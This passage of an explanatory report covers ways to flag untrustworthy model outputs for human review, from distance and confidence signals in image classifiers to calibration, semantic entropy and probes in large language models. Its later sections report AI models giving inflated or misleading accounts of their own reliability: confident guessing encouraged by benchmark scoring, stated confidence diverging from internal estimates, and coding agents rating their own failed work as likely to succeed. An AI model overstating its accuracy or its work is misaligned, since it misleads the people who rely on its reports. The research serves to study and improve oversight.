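One can also measure distance between a network's outputs. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the output is a list of ten probabilities. Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, averaged these lists over the correct predictions for each digit to get that digit's centre, or centroid. They set each digit's threshold at the distance from its centroid to the closest wrong prediction, and proposed that people judge every case at or beyond it.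 Only 4 of 9,838 correct predictions on test images were at or beyond the threshold.

The near-perfect separation would not hold in practice, because the distances for wrong predictions must have been measured to the centroid of the correct digit, and nobody knows the correct digit when a new image arrives. Those distances reached 1.40, close to the maximum possible of about 1.41, but an output can't lie much more than 0.95 from the centroid of the digit to which it gives the highest probability.

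A follow-up paper, *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (Sikar, Garcez and Weyde, 2025), has more realistic figures, although they come from the images the network trained on. A threshold of 0.70 caught 50 of the network's 926 mistakes. A threshold of 0.05 caught 839 but also flagged 4,105 correct answers, so the network was right on 83% of the flagged images. Its accuracy was 98.46% on all the images and 99.84% on those not flagged. In the invented hospital, the method would add little information beyond the model's confidence, because with only two possible answers the probability of "fracture" determines the whole output.

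### Counterfactual distance

A counterfactual is a version of the input changed just enough to alter the model's answer. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, find one for each of the other possible answers and average the distances to them. They then divide that average by the distance from the new input's embedding to the mean of all the training embeddings. A small score suggests that the input is unfamiliar, because unfamiliar inputs tend to lie near the boundaries between classes. Searching for exact counterfactuals is slow, so in their tests they used methods that search among the training examples of other classes.

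The results were uneven. On photographs in 100 classes, the average FPR95 was 13.8%, compared with 50.5% for the best established method. On photographs in 10 classes, it was 25.8%, slightly worse than the nearest-neighbour method's 24.1%. On 200 ImageNet classes, FPR95 ranged from 1.6% for one set of unfamiliar images to 73.6% for another.

The method's main attraction for an operator is that it can show the neighbours themselves. Stoica and colleagues display the closest training examples with the predicted label alongside the closest ones with other labels. In one of their examples, a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3. The display showed that none of the nearest 3s looked much like the 8, and that the 8's embedding was closer to the 2s than to the 3s. Similarly, a doctor looking at a child's X-ray could see that all its neighbours were adult bones without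 growth plates, which the doctor couldn't tell from a distance of 0.60 alone. Stoica and colleagues have not yet tested whether such displays help people decide.

### Choices that change the answer

The same X-ray can pass or fail depending on how the hospital sets up the distance calculation, starting with which layer of the network it uses. Raw pixels are a poor basis because moving the arm slightly changes thousands of them. Stoica and colleagues found that embeddings separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than the input did, and Sun and colleagues got better results from the network's main embedding than from a smaller one computed from it during training. Jiang and colleagues saw little difference between the late layers they tried for the trust score. Retraining the network changes every embedding, so the hospital must then rebuild the store and reset the threshold.

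The network's training method also affects the results. In ImageNet tests by Sun and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour method had an FPR95 of 54.7% with ordinary training and 38.5% with contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in the embedding space.

When all embeddings have length 1, straight-line distance and the angle between embeddings rank neighbours identically. Mahalanobis distance can rank them differently because it gives more weight to directions in which the training images vary little. The hospital also has fewer settings to choose with Mahalanobis distance, because it has no k.

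A larger k protects better against stray training images but makes rare, legitimate cases look strange. If the hospital has 60 training images of a rare fracture and sets k to 100, even a textbook example will have a distant 100th neighbour. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for photographs in 10 classes, 200 for 100 classes and 1,000 for ImageNet. *Catalyst* (2026) describes a variant that averages the distances to the k nearest neighbours. For the adult wrist with neighbours at 0.10, 0.14 and 0.22, that gives 0.15 instead of 0.22. Sun and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well, but each needs its own threshold.

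The stored embeddings need not take up much space. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and at 2,048 numbers per embedding they take up about 10 gigabytes. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the images and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, the FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. A hospital should be more careful with rare conditions, because a random 1% sample has a better than even chance of missing all 60 rare fractures.

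### Where the benchmarks stand

Studies disagree on whether the nearest-neighbour method or Mahalanobis distance works better. In 2022, Sun and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 54.7% for the nearest-neighbour method on an ordinary ImageNet network, against 87.4% for Mahalanobis distance. The nearest-neighbour method let through 11% of close-up textures but 78% of photographs of places. In 2025, Müller and Hein found that Mahalanobis distance did better on average across their 44 networks, even before normalisation. Sun and colleagues had normalised the embeddings for their own method, which may explain part of its lead in their study.

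More recent tests separate far-OOD images, which have little in common with the training classes, from near-OOD images, which resemble them closely. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, ran 18 detectors on OpenOOD, a widely used public benchmark, with ImageNet as the familiar data. The table gives the AUROC for near-OOD and then far-OOD images on three networks:

| Signal | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
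|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (highest softmax probability) | 0.74 / 0.86 | 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.74 / 0.91 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.71 / 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.79 / 0.93 | 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 0.80 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.79 / 0.94 |

Detectors now handle far-OOD images well, but near-OOD images remain difficult. On two of the three networks, nearest-neighbour distance separated near-OOD images less well than plain confidence did. Its FPR95 on these images was 71% to 74%. Shin and Kim explain that near-OOD images activate the features typical of their assigned class much as familiar images do, whereas far-OOD images fail to activate many of those features. Children's X-rays are probably near-OOD, since a child's forearm has most of the features of an adult's.

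Shin and Kim give detectors an additional signal, a Mahalanobis distance that uses only the 16 directions most characteristic of the predicted class. It moderately improved near-OOD detection for all 18 detectors on all seven networks they tried. On ResNet-50, it raised the nearest-neighbour method's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75.

Choosing a better network can help more than choosing a better signal. In the tests by Müller and Hein, the strongest network averaged an FPR95 of 17.7% with normalised Mahalanobis distance. Even with plain confidence, that network averaged 27.0%, which was better than the 49.5% from the best of 16 methods on an ordinary ResNet-50.

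Some published gains also come from how researchers tune their detectors. Many fit a detector on part of a set of unfamiliar images and test it on the rest of the same set. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) instead tested detectors on sets not used for fitting. The AUROC of a simple linear detector on ImageNet embeddings fell from 0.99 to 0.92. On photographs in 100 classes, it fell from 0.95 to 0.75, below the 0.81 of a distance score that needed no fitting. The detector had mostly learned to recognise the set of images it was fitted on. Tuning a single constant on the benchmark's designated validation set did not inflate results in this way.

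A detector fitted to children's X-rays from one clinic may therefore do little more than recognise that clinic's images. To find out, the hospital would have to test the detector on unfamiliar images from another source, such as a different clinic or the new machine.

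## When do the signals mislead, and does combining them help?

Li and colleagues argue that tuning cannot make confidence or distance a reliable test for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, because classifiers are trained only to tell known classes apart. An image from another population may lie close to the training data and be easy for the network to label, and an image from the familiar population may lie far from the training data and be hard to label.

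These experiments test whether the signals detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, but an operator needs to know whether the recommendation is wrong. A signal that is bad at detecting OOD inputs may still be good at finding mistakes.

### Why distance misses unfamiliar images

Sometimes a network embeds unfamiliar images among familiar ones, and no distance measure can then separate them. Li and colleagues' network, trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, classified 95% of those images correctly, but its embeddings of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats, so distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

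To see how much this matters in larger networks, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on their embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Unlike a real detector, this "oracle" had already seen examples of what it was supposed to detect. It still couldn't separate the two groups cleanly on the harder test sets. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for any method based on embeddings. That is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary between the groups, while some distance scores can draw a curved one. But the result suggests that the embeddings often lack the information needed to tell the groups apart.

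In other cases the embedding contains the information needed to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, but irrelevant differences obscure it. An embedding can contain thousands of numbers, and only a few may differ between the two sets of images. Li and colleagues kept only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in which the two sets together varied most, using whichever count worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

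The invented hospital couldn't copy this method, because choosing the directions requires examples of the unfamiliar images. The best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image can also be bad for another. The 32 that worked best on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, made it harder to detect close-up textures and photographs of wildlife. In the hospital, the directions that help detect a child's growth plate may not help detect a metal implant. Shin and Kim found some useful directions using only training data, 16 for each class, but their gains on near-OOD images were moderate.

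### Why confidence misses them

Confidence misleads in two opposite ways. One is that it can be low for familiar images that are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so low confidence in any one label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues used confidence and similar scores to separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

A network can also label unfamiliar images with high confidence. Confidence was no better than chance at identifying photographs of striped patterns as unfamiliar, even though they look nothing like most ImageNet classes. A small network trained on cars and trucks labeled dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it labeled real trucks. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average.

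An out-of-distribution benchmark counts a flag on a familiar but ambiguous image as a false alarm. A doctor would still want to know that the model can't distinguish a crack from a shadow, even if the patient is an ordinary adult. Confident mistakes on unfamiliar images are worse, because the doctor gets no warning.

### Ensembles, outliers and larger networks

Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies, including ensembles, which are meant to detect unfamiliar images by measuring how much separately trained networks disagree. As the amount of familiar training data grows, the networks settle on the same solution and disagree less about all images, including unfamiliar ones. With unlimited training data, a hospital's networks would agree even on unfamiliar X-rays, so disagreement could not identify them. Li and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a related method, which estimates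 how uncertain the network's last layer is after training. As they added training images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, the method's ability to detect OOD inputs fell towards that of a single network.

Outlier exposure trains a network to be unsure about a chosen set of unfamiliar images. In tests, it improved detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also made the network worse at its main task, with accuracy on altered versions of familiar images falling by more than 10%. A hospital that used this method might get more warnings about children's X-rays but also more misreadings of adult X-rays from the second machine.

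Adding an "anything else" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters, which look more like porcupines than cups.

Larger networks trained on more varied data help. On ImageNet-OOD, the share of unfamiliar images that passed a confidence threshold fell from 83% with a small network to 56% with a very large one pretrained on internet-scale data. The oracle's error was still above 5% even for that large network.

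In a CSET-funded project, the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory also found a benefit from pretraining. It evaluated more than 500 models on images of animals, tumours and land use, using five reliability measures, including calibration and detection of OOD inputs. Most changes to training improved only one measure. Starting from a pretrained model slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data but improved the other measures.

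### Which signal finds the mistakes?

Failure detection tests a signal against the model's actual errors, regardless of where the inputs come from. Guérin and colleagues call the inputs that a model gets right its scope. A monitor should then reject inputs outside this scope, including familiar images that the model gets wrong, and accept unfamiliar images that the model gets right. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a 2026 study of vision systems for landing aircraft, adopts the same distinction and describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

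The largest comparison of this kind is in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. It scores each signal by the error rate on the cases that remain after filtering, averaged over every possible threshold. These are some of its results for a pretrained vision transformer, with lower numbers being better:

| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from familiar hospitals | 0.01% | 0.12% |
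| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| Photographs from 100 familiar classes | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen varieties of familiar classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Damaged photographs from the 100 classes | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Photographs that include similar new classes | 23.8% | 21.9% |

Distance separated mistakes from correct answers better than confidence did only when the images included new classes, where every answer the network gives is wrong. Confidence did better in every other row, including the one for a new hospital. No method in the study beat plain confidence across the whole range of tests.

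The same study found that modern networks often produce probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, so confidence can't distinguish the right answers among them from the wrong ones. For a vision transformer sorting photographs into ten classes, this rounding reduced the AUROC for finding mistakes from 0.949 to 0.859. Storing the numbers at higher precision fixes the problem.

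Medical studies largely agree. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) covers a wide range of scans and other medical images, and none of its more advanced scores consistently beat softmax confidence. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, measured both abilities on the same images. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on images that had these additions. The table gives the AUROC for one of their two network designs:

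| Images | Signal | Finding rulers or annotations | Finding wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Skin | Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Breast | Confidence | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Breast | Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Distance was much better at finding the unfamiliar images, but on the ultrasound images it was hardly better than chance at finding wrong diagnoses. Filtering by distance sometimes left a less accurate set of answers than before. Confidence wasn't very good either. Its AUROC of 0.66 means a wrong diagnosis gets lower confidence than a right one only about two times in three. The datasets were also small, with fewer than 500 altered images in total.

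Anthony and Kamnitsas then edited the rulers and annotations out of the images to see how they had affected the diagnoses. Some of these marks had made the network more confident, possibly because they resembled patterns it had learned to associate with a diagnosis. A confidence threshold therefore kept a larger proportion of answers that were right only because of the ruler or annotation. A failure detection test counts these answers as successes, but relying on rulers could lead to mistakes at a clinic that uses them on different kinds of patients.

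Whether a detector flags a case may also depend on which sample of reference images it uses. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) treats the reproducibility of a verdict as separate from how unfamiliar the input is and how likely the classifier is to be wrong. It ranked OOD scores by reproducibility and by how well they found the classifier's mistakes, and one ranking was almost the reverse of the other. A hospital that stores only some of its training embeddings could check reproducibility by drawing a second sample and counting how many flags change.

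The best score also depends on how unfamiliar the images are. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. Scores based on probabilities were best at finding mistakes on familiar images. In an older type of image network, scores based on the shape of the embedding space became more competitive as the images became less familiar. Vision transformers didn't follow that pattern, so a hospital can't assume the best score for one network will suit its replacement.

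Using a score on a different kind of task is even riskier. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested models that predict patients' survival from scans. These models output risk over time rather than confidence in a class. When the scanner settings changed, some standard OOD scores rated familiar scans as more unfamiliar than those taken with the new settings.

### Four combinations of the signals

Setting a threshold for each signal sorts the invented hospital's X-rays into four groups. The doctor has least reason to intervene when an X-ray is close to the training images and the model is confident. Mistakes in this group, such as a missed hairline crack in an ordinary adult wrist, are the hardest to catch because neither signal gives a warning. A new image shouldn't look safe just because it resembles a training image that the model misclassified, and Guérin and colleagues found that detectors catch slightly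 more errors if engineers leave such training images out of the reference set. For one detector, the share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

If an X-ray is close to the training images but the model's confidence is low, the image is probably ambiguous, because the model was trained on many like it and still can't tell which answer is right. A radiologist may struggle with the same image, so an X-ray from another angle or an examination of the patient's wrist may be more useful than a second reading.

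The signals are hardest to interpret when an X-ray is far from the training data but the model's confidence is high. The model may have read a child's forearm correctly, or it may have labelled a dislocated elbow "no fracture". The hospital checked the confidence scores on familiar images, so it doesn't know whether a score of 95% means the model is right 95% of the time on unfamiliar ones. To find out, it has to measure the model's accuracy on that kind of patient.

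When an X-ray is far from the training data and the model's confidence is low, both signals warn of a mistake, so it makes sense to send these X-rays to a radiologist first. The model may still be right on most of them. The expected order of the four groups (near or far, with high or low confidence) is only a guess until the hospital counts the mistakes in each.

### Do two signals beat one?

Engineers can combine confidence and distance in a single score or give each its own threshold. In a single score, high confidence can cancel out a large distance, so a child's X-ray with 97% confidence might pass even if the model was trained only on adults. With separate thresholds, the distance alone would trigger human review.

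Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to confidence to get a single score. For some networks, the sum detected textures better than either signal alone, but it had no clear advantage on wildlife photographs or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, an established hybrid, wasn't consistently better either. When an unfamiliar image has the same embedding as a familiar one, its confidence is also the same because the network computes its answer from the embedding, so combining the signals can't distinguish the two images.

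Li, Sha and colleagues tested two thresholds in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. Their scoring uses the best pair of thresholds for each test. Two can therefore never do worse than one, since the second can be set so low that everything passes, and only the size of the gain is informative. With ImageNet as the familiar data, adding nearest-neighbour distance to confidence reduced the error rate, averaged over all thresholds, from 24.1% to 22.9% when the unfamiliar images were near-OOD. The relative improvement was much larger for far-OOD images, where the rate fell from 9.8% to 7.9%.

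A hospital has to choose its thresholds before it knows which unfamiliar images will arrive. Li, Sha and colleagues simulated this by setting thresholds with one set of unfamiliar photographs and testing them on handwritten digits. The better single signal had an F1 score of 24.9, and the pair scored 26.0. F1 is higher when a system accepts many correct answers and few wrong ones. With thresholds chosen on the digits themselves, the better single signal would have scored 30.3 and the pair 31.9, so choosing the right threshold for one signal mattered more than adding a second.

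Anthony and Kamnitsas got better results by applying two thresholds in sequence, first removing images far from the training data and then those with low model confidence. The remaining diagnoses were more accurate, and fewer of them depended on a ruler or annotation in the image, but the system also rejected more cases.

The clearest gain comes from a study of brain recordings. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a network to judge whether short segments of electroencephalography (EEG) were normal. They then made a second copy of the test data with the wrong sampling rate, a common error when clinics use different equipment. Their detector uses a separate generative model rather than distance from the training examples. This model learns what normal input data look like by turning recordings into random noise and back,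 and the detector flags a recording if the resulting noise doesn't have the expected statistical pattern.

They set the detector to reject about 1% of familiar recordings, and the confidence threshold to reject any answer with less than a 60% chance of being right:

| Rule | Familiar only: answered | Familiar only: accuracy | Half altered: answered | Half altered: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
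| Answer everything | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Reject unfamiliar recordings | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Reject low confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Reject both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Confidence provided nearly all the benefit on familiar recordings but was almost useless on the mixed set. The figures imply that the network was confident enough to answer about 90% of the altered recordings, slightly more than the 88% for familiar ones. When the two signals were combined, the detector removed nearly all of the altered recordings, and confidence then removed some of the difficult familiar ones. The network had been right on only about 55% of the recordings that the combined rule rejected, so a neurologist wouldn't have to be very accurate to do better.

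The table covers one severe change, and some others reduced accuracy less. It also suggests that when a detector rejects nearly everything from one machine, checking the machine's settings is a better response than sending half the recordings to a neurologist.

### When is it worth detecting unfamiliar cases?

Bomatter and Gouk accept the central argument of Li and colleagues. In their tests, confidence and similar scores were mostly no better than chance at detecting altered recordings. But they conclude that detection is valuable when a large shift makes the model fail, provided engineers use a separate detection method.

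Li and colleagues are sceptical of generative models too, because an improbable input needn't come from another population. They imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is could assign any dog a probability 100 times lower than any cat, though the training set includes both. The EEG results also show why raw probability can mislead. When Bomatter and Gouk filtered out most of the high frequencies, raw probability had an AUROC of 0.016, which means the model almost always assigned the altered recordings a higher probability than the originals. The noise test had an AUROC of 0.990 on the same recordings. Generative models can therefore work well as detectors, at least for EEG, if engineers don't rely on probability alone.

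The two groups also differ on what a system should do about covariate shift, where familiar classes look different. For mild changes such as noisy images or a new hospital, Li and colleagues would often prefer a model that still answers correctly to one that raises an alarm. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes hide or distort the visual cues that a clinical decision depends on. Even a robust model can't find a crack that the image doesn't show, so the system should flag such images.

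Both positions make sense for the invented hospital. A change of contrast leaves the fracture visible, and the hospital should try to make the model cope with it. A plaster cast may hide the fracture, so a warning is appropriate. But the doctor can't tell from the size of an OOD score which of these has happened. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested several detectors that easily separated ordinary photographs from altered ones and from new classes. Their scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped so heavily that they were a poor guide to the kind. The doctor has to look at the X-ray to learn whether an alarm comes from a cast, a child's growth plates or the new machine.

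## Do the signals work for large language models?

The hospital's fracture model chooses between two answers and gives each a probability. A large language model writes free text, such as a reply to a doctor's question, a summary of a patient's notes or a computer program. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at every step a softmax gives each possible token a probability of coming next. These probabilities don't measure how likely a claim in the text is to be true.

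A model's confidence in an answer can differ from the probability it gives to a particular wording, partly because the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues point out that a model asked for the capital of France might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Suppose these three wordings have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 15%, and wrong answers share the remaining 5%. The model has put 95% on Paris, but no single wording gets more than 50%. Long answers also look less certain than short ones, because the probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Ten tokens at 90% each give about 35%. Averaging over the tokens removes the penalty for length, but it doesn't add up the different wordings.

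### Token probabilities

Token probabilities are easiest to interpret when the whole answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

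Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes the probability of the final token less useful. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) argues that the last token only extracts the conclusion of the reasoning. Once the reasoning favours "fracture", the model writes "fracture" with near certainty, even if the reasoning contains a mistake.

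An operator who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can read every token probability. Providers of commercial models often restrict access to these probabilities. Token probabilities for GPT-4 were unavailable when Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran the experiments in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but OpenAI had made them available by the time the paper came out.

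### Confidence stated in words or numbers

The operator can also ask the model how confident it is, which requires only the ability to send it text. But the answer is also generated text, and may not reflect anything the model has computed about its accuracy. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes evidence that models imitate how people express certainty in the training data. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models trained to follow instructions state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

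A model's confidence also depends on how the operator asks. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. A doctor might therefore get a lower confidence score by pasting the model's answer into a new conversation.

Larger commercial models do better, but unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them, whose makers have since released newer versions, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions needed spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for a fact the model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a given day. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence gets a Brier score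 of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models at the time, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%.

An operator with enough checked answers can correct a model's confidence scores without the provider's help. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) did this for GPT-5-mini, using 1,000 labelled cases for each task. On a humour-rating task, the ECE fell from 0.329 to about 0.03. But the Brier score only fell to 0.235, close to the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would give, so the corrected scores would hardly have helped anyone choose which answers to recheck.

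### Agreement among repeated samples

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. If ten replies agree, the model's answer is at least stable. To check this, the operator has to pay for ten replies but needs only their text.

Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, measures this agreement by meaning rather than wording:

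1. The operator samples several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. A language model compares the answers in pairs. It puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question.
3. The operator calculates the share of answers in each group, p(c), and from these the semantic entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and rises as they spread over more groups. The full version weights each answer by its token probabilities. The version above, which only counts answers, performed about as well and also works when the provider hides the probabilities.

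In the invented results below, all ten replies to each question are worded differently. The second question comes from Farquhar and colleagues, who found that a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

| Question | Ten replies, grouped by meaning | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
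| What is the capital of France? | 10 Paris | 2.30 | 0 |
| What is the target of sotorasib? | 7 G12C, 3 G12D | 2.30 | 0.61 |
| When is a little-known person's birthday? | 4, 3, 2 and 1 for four dates | 2.30 | 1.28 |

For the sotorasib question, the calculation is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61. Grouping answers by meaning can separate the three questions, which counting wordings can't do.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the ordinary entropy of the token sequences. The method can group answers incorrectly. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, so a correct date was scored as uncertain.

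A more serious weakness is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, for instance because its training data repeat a misconception. If all ten replies had named G12D, the semantic entropy would have been zero. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested agreement on answers that two small models had given with a probability of at least 0.95. The AUROCs were 0.535 and 0.516, barely better than chance, because the models mostly repeated their mistakes. Semantic entropy also scored only 0.595 on the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), so the 0.790 may not carry over to a new task. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) proposes sampling from several models, so that the others can outvote one that is consistently wrong.

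### Classifiers trained on activations

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which are similar to the embedding of an X-ray. Engineers can collect activations from questions with known answers and train a small classifier, called a probe, to use these activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. Another kind of probe predicts the semantic entropy. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such probes as an alternative to repeated sampling that requires less computation.

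A model's activations can contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence leaves out. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one direction in the activations carried a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy, while the model's stated confidence varied along a nearly perpendicular direction and was almost unrelated to that estimate.

However, probes can fail on unfamiliar questions. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on the last layer of each model they tested. It did worse than semantic entropy even on familiar kinds of questions, and its performance fell further when the test questions came from a different dataset. An operator also needs the model's weights to read its activations, so only the provider can build a probe for a closed commercial model.

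### How training for helpfulness affects calibration

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer, often through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early sign that post-training harms calibration. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before post-training but not after.

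Nakkiran and colleagues extended the comparison to free text. They sampled 50 replies per question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Pre-trained models that answered directly, including small ones, were well calibrated because pre-training penalises miscalibration. If a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its training loss by shifting some probability to other answers. The model can learn this correction if it can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing.

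Reinforcement learning doesn't include the same penalty, and many post-trained models were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model. The pre-trained version and one trained further on example answers were better calibrated than the third, which had also learned from people's preferences between answers. Reasoning before answering also disrupted calibration, because a model can't predict its answer before working it out. On school mathematics problems, pre-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only slightly more than half of their answers, or less.

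Training on problems with checkable answers, the method behind many reasoning models, also raises models' confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models were overconfident on mathematics before this training, with an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.3, and became more overconfident after it. Rewarding calibration during training helps, but Lee and Lee note in *RL-ARC* (2026) that models trained this way with earlier methods still become overconfident when the questions change.

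Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way benchmarks are scored encourages models to hallucinate. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine scored answers this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for abstaining. Developers who optimise models for such benchmarks therefore reward confident guesses.

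They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so the model does better to abstain. This is Chow's threshold rule applied to exam scoring. The argument shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under current scoring, but not how much of the overconfidence in commercial models comes from this incentive. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation does not depend on benchmarks, since reinforcement learning could damage calibration whatever the score rewarded.

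### Agents working through long tasks

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. Its operator wants to know whether the whole task will succeed, preferably before it ends.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software tasks, most of which required changes to several files. A second copy of each model then estimated the chance that the finished code would work. It could read the files but not the test results. In other runs, it made the estimate before the work began or after looking for bugs.

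| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the task | AUROC: before | AUROC: after | AUROC: after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three were badly overconfident, and their estimates hardly separated good code from bad. Seeing the finished code seemed to make the estimates less informative, perhaps because plausible code is reassuring, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Estimates made partway through were no better on the whole. They usually fell as the work went on, by about as much for successes as for failures. Looking for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence in good and bad code alike and reduced its ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but ordinary recalibration of its first estimates reduced ECE to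 0.01.

Stated confidence did much better in Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Last Step Matters*. Five open-weight models answered difficult questions by searching the web and reported their confidence at each step. The confidence they reported at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. For both models compared this way, it beat every measure of agreement among eight repeated runs, including semantic entropy, on the two web-browsing benchmarks. On a set of expert-level exam questions, a form of semantic entropy did better.

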